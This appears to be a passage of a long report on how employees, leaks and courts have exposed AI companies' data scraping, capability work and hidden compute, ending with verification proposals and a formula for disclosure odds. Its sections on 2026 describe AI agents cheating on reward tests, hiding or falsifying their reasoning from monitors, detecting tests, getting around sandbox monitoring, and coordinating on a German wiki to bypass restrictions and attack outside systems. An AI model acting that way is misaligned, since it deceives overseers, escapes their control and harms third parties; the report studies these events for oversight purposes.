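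The second leak was about the chip company Nvidia, which was also building a video model. 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day* drew on Slack messages, emails, other documents and an interview with an anonymous former employee. Staff had compiled 38.5 million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, according to Notebookcheck, and wrote of collecting 80 years' worth a day. At that rate, the whole collection would take about eight weeks, and the million hours attributed to OpenAI would take a day and a half. Willison (2024) notes that the team downloaded the videos with an open-source tool, through a rotating set of internet addresses.

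The Nvidia messages also show that employees asked whether the company could legally use YouTube videos and academic datasets, and that managers told them they had clearance from the highest levels. Nvidia did not dispute the collection and said it complied fully with "the letter and the spirit of copyright law". A YouTube creator, David Millette, then filed a class action against the company for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, according to 404 Media.

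In October 2024, Suchir Balaji told the New York Times, under his own name, that OpenAI's use of copyrighted data broke the law. He had left the company that August after nearly four years, and part of his job had been to gather data for GPT-4. According to PetaPixel's *Former OpenAI Employee Condemns the Company’s Data Scraping Practices* (2024), he treated that work as a research project at the time and told the newspaper that researchers can generally train on anything. eDiscovery Today's *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law* (2024) notes that the New York Times was itself suing OpenAI over copyright.

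Balaji's central claim was a legal argument about "fair use", which in American law allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. Balaji published an essay that went through these factors, according to Legal Dive. OpenAI maintains that its training is fair use. Anyone could examine Balaji's reasoning, but his knowledge of how OpenAI gathered the data was much harder for outsiders to test. Fortune (2025) reports that he was prepared to testify, but he died before he could.

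Police found Balaji dead in his San Francisco apartment on 26 November 2024. The city's medical examiner determined that he had died by suicide, and the police found no evidence of foul play, according to Fortune (2024). The examiner reached the same conclusion in the full report, released in February 2025, but Balaji's parents have questioned that conclusion.

### Pirated books at Meta

Some Meta employees' doubts about using pirated books became public through a lawsuit, not by the employees' choice. In 2023, a group of authors sued Meta, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, for training its Llama models on their books without permission. Early in 2025, the court released internal messages and memos that Meta had been required to hand over. In a message from April 2023, an engineer wrote that torrenting from a company laptop did not feel right. Torrenting is downloading a file in pieces from other users,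 usually while uploading pieces to them. According to one memo, the AI team had approval to use LibGen, an online library of pirated books, after someone escalated the question to "MZ", presumably Mark Zuckerberg. Another employee warned that press coverage of a dataset Meta knew to be pirated could weaken the company's position with regulators. The plaintiffs' lawyers later said that Meta had downloaded more than 80 terabytes from pirate libraries.

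During discovery, a stage of American civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. This can reveal information even if no employee had the courage to volunteer it. If an engineer mentioned a doubt in a message to a colleague, the company has to preserve the message and produce it. Discovery can also bring together messages from several teams, so lawyers can compare what engineers did with what managers knew, which a single employee can seldom do in a company that compartmentalises its work.

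But somebody first has to suspect enough to sue, and a judge has to let the case proceed. A leak can prompt that suspicion, as it did for Millette. Even then, conversations with lawyers usually stay privileged, court orders keep much of the rest confidential, and a settlement can end the process early. Katyal adds that proprietary algorithms tend to be hard to obtain through discovery. Judge Vince Chhabria refused Meta's request to keep some of its documents sealed because he thought the company wanted to avoid bad publicity rather than protect itself from competitors. By then, almost two years had passed since the engineer's message.

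The authors lost their main claim despite these documents. In June 2025 Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on their books was fair use, largely because they had argued the case badly. He said the ruling did not make such training lawful in general, and he left open a claim that Meta had distributed books while torrenting them. That same month another judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

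### How well outsiders could check the claims

| Route | Cases | What outsiders could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named interview | Balaji | His identity, former job and legal reasoning | What he saw inside OpenAI |
| Anonymous interviews | Meta's glasses; OpenAI's YouTube transcripts | Whether sources agreed with each other, and how the company answered | Who the sources were, and how much they saw |
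| Leaked documents | Runway; Nvidia; Project Lily | The files, if the outlet published them | Whether the files were complete, and what the final model learned from |
| Regulator | Project Nightingale, after the press reports | The outcome, if the regulator announced it | Most of the evidence |
| Court discovery | Meta's pirated books | Documents the court unsealed, and testimony under oath | Whatever stayed sealed or privileged |

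Court discovery produced the most reliable evidence, followed by leaked documents. A published file such as Runway's may show what a company planned to collect better than any interview, because channel owners can look up their own channels in it. In the glasses, Project Lily and keystroke cases, though, the company's own confirmation settled more than the leaked material could have alone. Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia mostly defended what they had done instead of denying it.

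The effectiveness of the regulatory route is harder to judge. In both the glasses and Nightingale cases, regulators acted after the press had reported the story. They did so again in 2018, when Christopher Wylie revealed that his former firm, Cambridge Analytica, had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles for political advertising. Katyal counts him among the first technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, and credits him with triggering a series of federal inquiries. Agencies usually keep tips confidential, so the known cases probably understate how often employees go to a regulator first.

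The data engineer in the invented case could produce a document like the Runway spreadsheet, listing the sources, the volumes and the people assigned to download the material. It would not show whether the material was used to train a released model, and the duty to describe the material generally depends on that. A court could order the company to produce records of the final training run, but only if someone had sued.

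## What have employees revealed about capability work?

Employees who have spoken about what their company's AI can do, or what it is for, have usually had less evidence than those who expose data collection, who can often produce a list of files. Some of the most widely read statements about capability work are forecasts.

### Maven and Dragonfly

In September 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. The programme was public, but Google's part in it was not. Employees who found out discussed it on internal mailing lists, and Gizmodo broke the story in March 2018, a little over five months after Google joined. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to pull out, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract.

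It is unclear how many employees knew about Maven before that internal discussion. The Intercept reported that a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about Dragonfly, a censored search app the company was building for China. Work began in spring 2017 and stayed secret until The Intercept revealed it on 1 August 2018. Most of Google's staff learned of it from the news. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more information about the ethics of their work, and at least one senior scientist resigned. A Google executive told the US Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended the project.

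In both cases staff objected to what Google was building and for whom. Such claims are fairly easy to settle because they depend on whether a contract or prototype exists. Google eventually acknowledged both projects. A claim that a model is dangerous is harder to settle because it also depends on how the model was tested.

### GPT-4 in India

In August 2024, two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to California policymakers during the debate over a state AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that they accused the company of breaching its internal safety procedures when it deployed GPT-4 in India. They also said they had left because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI responsibly.

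Kokotajlo had given the New York Times more detail that June. He said that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It then acknowledged that some had used an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The central fact is therefore about as well established as an insider's claim can be, since Microsoft confirmed it despite having good reason to deny it. But Microsoft ran the tests, so OpenAI's share of the blame depends on what it knew and allowed. The public learned of the tests more than a year after GPT-4 was released.

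Both men had also signed that summer's "Right to Warn" letter, which asked AI companies to protect whistleblowers. Kokotajlo said then that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. In September 2024 Saunders told a Senate hearing that the company had repeatedly put quick releases ahead of thorough testing and might therefore miss dangerous abilities in later systems. No single document could settle his claim the way Microsoft's admission settled the one about India.

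### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the companies. The sources said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

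Her sources described two technical causes. One is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries things and is rewarded for passing tests. A more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety controls. The other is that, according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their step-by-step reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies whoever is checking it. Researchers have long monitored models by reading this reasoning, which models write out before they answer.

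Employees disagree about what to do. Some think researchers can fix the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to use the strongest models only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said it may hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the statements Mills quotes, neither company denies what the sources said about the models.

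Portfolio points out that the article contains no comparable measurements of how controllable the models are, or of the conditions in which safeguards failed. A reader cannot tell whether "impossible to control" describes one model in one test or a general pattern. The number of sources helps somewhat, because a reporter can compare their accounts. But the two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees are probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter.

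Other evidence makes parts of the account more believable. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for over 150 years. Other mathematicians can check a proof. The claim about hidden reasoning fits research that OpenAI published in March 2025, which Portfolio summarises. If developers punish a model too strongly for suspicious reasoning, it can learn to conceal the reasoning and keep cheating. This makes the claim plausible but doesn't show how often the newest models conceal their reasoning.

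### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology may kill everyone by the end of the decade (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that executives and senior researchers speak more mildly to the press but express the same fear in private. PBS quotes his prediction that AI systems will soon be superhuman and able to "hack anything".

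Coxon was a fairly junior employee, according to KEYT, and had been at Anthropic for four months. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said that he left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares outright. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. According to Fortune (2026), sceptics see talk of extinction partly as a way to make AI products look powerful. Coxon, however, had little reason to advertise for Anthropic after giving up his shares.

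He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He therefore did not accuse Anthropic of misconduct. Several outlets called him a whistleblower, a term that fits only because he believed the work itself was dangerous. His most concrete statement was that models now detect when someone is testing them, which he called a daily fact of working with them. Outsiders with access to a model can check this, and developers have published similar findings.

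More senior people backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, a figure he called "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These are personal estimates with no record of past cases to calibrate them against, but they support Coxon's claim that people in senior technical jobs hold such fears.

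According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Anthropic replied that it had always acknowledged the dangers of AI as well as the benefits. It also said developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate, which is close to what Coxon had proposed. Coxon testified before the New York City Council on 5 October. Digital Journal's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) quotes him as saying the companies were "being extremely reckless given the stakes".

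Coxon's resignation was one of many that year. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described researchers leaving Anthropic and OpenAI with public warnings. Portfolio reported that three days after Coxon, Joe Benton, a departing member of an Anthropic safety team, wrote that several of his former colleagues were terrified of the risks of what they were building.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

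Months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests, two employees e-mailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the e-mails and reported that executives had ignored them. According to a caption in The Straits Times' reprint of the article, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives told the employees that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

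This evidence is much stronger than a forecast because the e-mails record what the employees said and when, and outside investigators later examined the same weakness. According to Portfolio, METR reported in October that OpenAI's internal monitoring on and before 21 July had gaps that let agents get around it. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the faults, but METR has not verified the fixes.

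In a Reuters report on years of security complaints, carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV and other outlets, three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools. These tools include its sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and nobody consistently checked the changes. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews. One source said it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

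In late September Reuters also reported that current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind accused their companies of rushing to build self-improving systems at the expense of control. According to Portfolio, the researchers said that people who build new models get more recognition than those who urge caution. Kokotajlo told Reuters that several former colleagues had come to him privately with their worries since the Hugging Face attack.

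The table separates what outsiders could in principle confirm from what remains a judgment.

| Disclosure | Facts that someone could check | Opinions and forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Letter on GPT-4 in India | Tests went ahead without the safety board's approval; Microsoft confirmed this | OpenAI cannot be trusted to develop AI responsibly |
| Coxon's statements | Models recognise tests; he had seen no compromise of safety at Anthropic | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade; companies are reckless |
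| Two employees' e-mails | The date and wording of the warnings; the state of the monitoring, which METR later examined | Few |
| Reuters' sources on security | How OpenAI stored its code and reviewed its tools; OpenAI disputes part of this | Management cared more about competitors than about security |
| Sources in Mills | Hidden reasoning and failures of containment, if the companies released the test results | The models are too dangerous to release; executives will choose profit |

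### Who revealed the break-ins of 2026?

Someone other than an employee was usually the first to disclose the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems. Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI did. Portfolio dates OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July. In its investigation, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July.

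Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, uncovered another incident while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries Reuters' report of 4 September, describes more than 15,000 edits that agents had made to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The agents had used it since May as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and bypass OpenAI's restrictions. About half the usernames suggested a link to OpenAI, and public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

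Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that a moderator began deleting the pages in June and that the agents responded by making backups. The moderator therefore saw the intrusion well before the researchers did, but may not have known who was behind it. OpenAI disputes that it was hacking. Bonifacic (2026) reported the same day, in *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, that the company said it was investigating.

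Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said some of the company's investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said the incident had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

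Koch says the agents also targeted an Australian Medicare website and websites of US government agencies. OpenAI itself appears to have disclosed the activity on the US government sites in late September, but it is less clear who first revealed the Medicare incident. Asked about the delays, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and accused them of mishandling sensitive information, an accusation they dispute. Anthropic announced that its own models had attacked three organisations.

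Victims and researchers could find these incidents because the agents acted on other people's computers. If a model shows the same ability only inside a working sandbox, as in the capability case, outsiders have nothing to find. Unless the company reports the result or lets in an evaluator, only the researcher and his colleagues can reveal it.

### Could a company automate its research in secret?

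Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that a company could conceal far more than a single test result. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, written before the incidents of 2026, he defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He estimated that companies typically had a new frontier ability for three to nine months before they announced it. He expected that gap to grow as companies shared less information between teams and as AI took over more of the research, leaving fewer people involved than in Maven or Dragonfly.

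The company's leaders would have reasons to stay silent, since disclosure might provoke a public backlash, speed up the race with competitors, or lead the government to stop them. Meanwhile they would use the system to build stronger ones. Kokotajlo also expects them to tell the White House, because a president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might be alarmed enough to shut it down. One who already knew and supported it would tend to regard the whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then decide whether the systems were trustworthy, and Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely get it wrong.

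*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers the main objections to the idea that an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI systems, could happen in secret. The essay concludes that this is somewhat unlikely but plausible. One objection is that computing power is hard to hide, which is relevant to the cluster case.

**Staff would talk.** A few hundred people kept Dragonfly quiet for over a year, longer than the three to nine months Kokotajlo had in mind, but somebody eventually talked, and Google later abandoned the project. In 2026 more than two dozen people discussed unreleased models with Axios, so a company could hardly conceal that such models exist, but they revealed few specifics. No employee appears to have publicly exposed the wiki incident in the weeks after OpenAI learned of it, and the e-mails about poor monitoring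 reached the public only after the agents had done damage. Staff may be quite good at revealing that something is wrong but much slower to reveal what it is. The objection is also stronger at a company like OpenAI, where many engineers could see other projects' code, than at one that strictly limits access between projects.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company could replace most of its staff with AI systems that cannot quit and whose every action it can record. It could also use AI to watch the remaining employees' computers and keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive projects. The DseWiki incident counts against this as a way to keep secrets, because outsiders caught OpenAI's agents through the thousands of messages they wrote on a public website for months. A company that relied on such agents to keep a secret would first have to solve the control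 problem that its own employees are warning about. If it did, the argument that secrecy is possible would be much stronger.

Training a very powerful model might require constant interaction with millions of users, which Kokotajlo concedes would make secrecy difficult. The models behind the Hugging Face attack were unreleased, so they reached that level of skill without customers of their own, though their training may have used what users of earlier models typed. Customers also weren't the ones who exposed them. A company also needs money, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* guesses that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion. The company could raise part of this by selling weaker models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do while keeping stronger ones back. Investors might still learn something, because a listed company takes a considerable legal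 risk if it misleads shareholders about its most important product. Anthropic has since listed its shares on the Nasdaq.

There is good evidence that **foreign intelligence would find out**. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messages. Afterwards Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, gave some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to reach some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository, according to the Reuters report on security complaints, which NDTV carried. A foreign intelligence service could presumably do at least as well.

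Kokotajlo agrees that China would find out, and he uses this as an argument against secrecy. If rivals will know anyway, the company loses one of its main justifications for keeping everyone else uninformed. Spies don't publish what they find, so a project can be known to a rival and still be secret from the public. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The 2023 hack is a small example, since OpenAI told its employees about it that year but the public didn't learn of it until July 2024.

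An employee who speaks out might not be believed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that the public will dismiss a claim such as "our AI can now design bioweapons" as hype but take reports of actual harm more seriously. Events in 2026 partly support this. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, but readers could verify almost nothing in it. Von Arx and Byrd, by contrast, could point to 15,000 edits. Companies can also explain withholding a model in ways that outsiders cannot test. The essay describes a hypothetical developer that says its model cheats too much to release but uses it at full speed internally. Nothing shows that OpenAI or Anthropic is doing this, and their safety concerns may well be sincere, but outsiders could not tell the difference.

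One reader of the essay replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as the model's outputs, logs of it doing research on its own, or internal correspondence about the results. The essayist then became somewhat more optimistic that an employee could make a credible claim. Kokotajlo would prefer companies to publish their models' abilities and their safety arguments, and to let employees criticise those arguments in public without prior approval. The researcher in the capability case has no such permission. He has the test logs, but showing them to anyone outside would mean taking confidential files out of the company.

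## Would employees expose a hidden training cluster?

As of December 2026, no employee appears to have publicly exposed a covert training cluster. There may be none to expose, the people who know of one may have kept quiet, or a reporting office may be confidentially investigating a tip. Many American employees would have no violation to report, because the federal duty to report large clusters ended in January 2025. The closest evidence comes from cases of other hidden hardware, especially chips smuggled to China, and from older secrets that many people shared.

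### Data centres that outsiders found

Outsiders have identified several large data centres, apparently without help from anyone who worked on them. Gardizy's *How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals* describes passengers in a propeller plane photographing xAI's site in Memphis. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* linked Meta to a 600-acre project in Ohio whose developer was an obscure Delaware company. The research institute Epoch AI does this systematically in *Data Centers*, a public database that estimates the power and computing capacity of the largest sites from satellite images and permits.

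These methods are better at finding buildings than at showing what happens inside them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies rent computing power under contracts that are sometimes secret. Epoch also says that sites below 100 megawatts are less likely to be reported. At 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, a site just under 100 megawatts could hold about 75,000 H100s. Somebody at the AI company knows that it uses the site, even if the technicians there do not.

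### Smuggled chips

The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China in August 2022, and a black market followed. The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that 290,000 to 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips had reached China by the end of 2025. Moving that many chips must have involved many people. If insiders readily exposed hidden hardware, some of the known smuggling cases should have started with an insider's report.

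The published evidence consists mostly of records rather than employee disclosures. In 2025 US prosecutors accused two people in California of sending hundreds of H100s to China without licences. According to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*, they sent more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Southeast Asia, but the payments came from China and Hong Kong. Officials could not find the supposed recipient of a $28.4 million shipment to Singapore. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) describes a suspected ring in Texas that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. In 2026 prosecutors also charged three people linked to a Californian company with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers.

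The best-known allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. The Commerce and Justice Departments are criminally investigating whether it routed chips to Chinese companies. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that Nvidia says it had put Megaspeed on a block list by the summer of 2025. Shipping records show that Megaspeed still received more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips over the next eight months. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations. Nvidia says it takes them seriously and is cooperating with the criminal investigation, and Megaspeed says it is conducting its own investigation.

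Insiders may have helped the reporters. The New York Times relied partly on interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials, industry executives and other people it doesn't name. It also saw an internal Nvidia travel schedule, which could have come from an employee or from an investigator who had obtained it. Neither the Korea Times nor the New York Times identifies an Nvidia employee as the person who raised the alarm.

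In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over a scheme to smuggle nearly $40 million worth of servers to China. The 74 servers contained Nvidia's Blackwell chips. People who know about a smuggling scheme may be making money from it, and they risk prosecution if it comes out, so they have strong reasons to keep quiet.

Most of Nvidia's honest employees were probably in no position to notice chip smuggling. Only about three dozen of the company's 42,000 staff work on the team that checks compliance with trade law, according to The Business Times. American legislators have proposed paying for tips about smuggling, which might encourage more insiders to report it.

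Insiders would be less necessary if outsiders could tell from a model's published weights which type of chip trained it. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, says he has done this for Chinese models, using traces in their weights and no leaked information. He says four leading Chinese developers used banned Blackwell chips. The Blaze reports no independent confirmation. Even if the method works, it needs a model's weights, so it could not reveal a cluster whose models the company never publishes.

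### Visits to a verifier

Researchers who design ways to enforce international agreements on AI expect more from employees than the smuggling cases would suggest. No such agreement exists yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that has not been through formal peer review, proposes six "layers" of checks:

1. Security features built into AI chips
2. Devices that intercept the data passing between chips
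3. Sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
4. Whistleblower programmes
5. Interviews with staff
6. The work of national intelligence agencies

Each layer is meant to catch violations on its own if fully built. Engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology in the first three, so the layers that depend on people could start soonest. But Baker and colleagues rate the reliability of those layers as unclear.

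They treat satellite images, financial audits and suppliers' records as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. But evading one method can create witnesses for another. A state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and that company's employees would know about it.

Encryption protects a message in transit, but it does not help an employee who is writing it in front of a security camera or on a computer the employer has tampered with. Baker and colleagues therefore want the whistleblower programme to have employees talk in person, in a building that the verifier (the body that checks compliance) physically controls, such as a small office near the company's own.

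If only whistleblowers went there, the employer could identify them by watching who went in. The agreement would therefore require the company to send various relevant employees at regular intervals, whether or not they had anything to report. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the company could not identify whistleblowers by how long they stayed.

Employees would also check the company's declarations during these visits. The company would load the declarations onto a personal computer, and one representative from each side would supervise the employee using it, without seeing the screen or keyboard. This would assure both sides that the employee had read the declarations and that the verifier had not. The verifier could also take a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, to check that the company had made the same claims elsewhere.

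The two sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a possible violation in general terms and say where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. The two sides would also agree on which questions the verifier may ask, so that employees could tell their employer if the verifier was trying to learn trade secrets.

If the engineer in the cluster case reported the missing hall, her employer would know that she had visited the verifier, but also that her colleagues had.

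The company knows best who its relevant employees are, and it has a strong incentive to leave out those who work only on the hidden cluster. It could also send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking names against publications and social media, testing whether visitors know what someone in their job should know, and comparing the number of staff with what is normal for the work. These checks would probably work better for well-known researchers than for a maintenance crew. An impostor might also report the deception.

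Some suppliers have too many employees for all of them to visit. The chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000, so the verifier would have to concentrate on the most relevant employees and would miss some witnesses. For employees whom nobody is watching closely, anonymous messages over the internet may be good enough.

Anonymity could also fail after the visit. If a dozen technicians visit the verifier and inspectors arrive at the hall a week later, the company has only a dozen suspects. The verifier could wait until many more people had visited, but the cluster would keep running in the meantime. Rewards give employees a reason to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that someone can independently confirm.

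Perhaps the most serious weakness is that the visits require the cooperation of the company or state under suspicion. A refusal suggests it has something to hide, but it also leaves employees with no safe place to report what they know.

### How much other proposals depend on insiders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt superintelligence development, drafted a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. The paper also rates how useful different methods would be for finding clusters of various sizes. The table shows some of its ratings for one country checking on another, with sizes in H100-equivalents and a dash where the paper gives no rating.

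| Method | 10,000 or 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – | – |
| Monitoring of power use | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Tracking of chip sales | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
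| Whistleblower programmes | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

These ratings are the drafters' judgements, not test results. The drafters rate whistleblower programmes as only "somewhat useful" to a government searching for clusters of any size in its own country. This is probably because a government can demand sales records and search buildings at home, while foreign inspectors depend more on someone telling them where to look. The cluster case is domestic, so the lower rating probably fits it better.

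The drafters expect whistleblowers to come forward because countries would sign such an agreement only if many people already feared AI. That seems reasonable for the population as a whole, but a secret project would choose its staff and presumably avoid people who fear AI.

The agreement would protect contractors, suppliers, public officials and relatives as well as employees. It would void any contract that stopped them from reporting, and offer them asylum. The drafters note that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no comparable protection for informants. A credible tip could lead to an inspection within 24 hours of approval, but the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. Since the council's first members would be the United States and China, either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members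 a similar right to demand inspections at short notice, but none has ever used it.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how governments could also enforce a ban on certain AI research. Scher, who helped draft the MIRI agreement, lists 28 methods, grouped by target and roughly ranked by priority. Whistleblowers come first among the methods for finding covert projects. One reason to rank them highly is that research can need very little hardware. An analysis Scher cites found that developers used fewer than eight H100s for around half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing an idea at full scale takes far more chips, which makes a project easier to detect.

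Under another method on Scher's list, monitored companies would regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each declaring that no banned research was under way. Some people who would never volunteer information might still refuse to sign a statement they knew was false.

Chip records matter more than employees in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to control AI together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author also worked on the scenario, reports that the group expects the two countries to be able to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Manufacturers' customer records would lead to most of the chips outside large data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives a similar figure, about 99%, for the share of computing power in large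 data centres that countries could declare.

The scenario allows for a rival hiding the last 1.5% of chips. The group calculates that a covert project with so few chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and the group wants the agreement to achieve its aims before then. If the calculation is right, the agreement could survive even if no whistleblower came forward. The calculation is much less reassuring when a company hides a cluster from a regulator. In a contest between two countries, 10,000 chips would be negligible, but they could still train a model that the public or a regulator ought to know about.

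### The odds that somebody talks

None of these proposals includes a tested estimate of how likely an insider is to talk. A simple formula can at least show what the answer depends on:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

N is the number of people who know the secret, t is the number of years they have to keep it, and p is the chance that each person exposes it in a given year. Each person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, so the chance that everyone stays silent for all t years is (1 − p)^(Nt). P is the chance that at least one person exposes the secret, which is 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

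Nobody has measured p for AI companies, so the values here are only illustrative. Suppose p is 0.1% per person per year and the secret has to last two years. If 1,000 people know, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If 50 people know, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. A company can therefore make a hidden cluster much less likely to be exposed by telling fewer people about it.

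N should include only people who know enough to expose the secret. In the cluster case, 1,000 people might know that the hall exists, but perhaps only five of them have seen the list of sites that omits it. With N = 5, the chance of exposure over two years is only about 1%. If a verifier let all 1,000 read the entry for their own site, the chance would rise to 86%, even if each person were no more likely to report what they knew. This is probably the best argument for showing employees what their company has declared.

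A fast training run also leaves less time for anyone to talk. With 100,000 H100s, a company can pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 people speaks within that time is about 8%. But a hall for that many chips takes much longer to build, and the builders know about it too.

Dragonfly, Google's secret search app for China, gives a rough idea of what p might be at a technology company. A few hundred people kept it secret for about 16 months. If there were 300 of them, one exposure in 400 person-years suggests a rate of about 0.25% per person per year, somewhat higher than the rate in the illustration. This is only one case, and we know about it only because someone disclosed it.

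### Grimes's much lower rate

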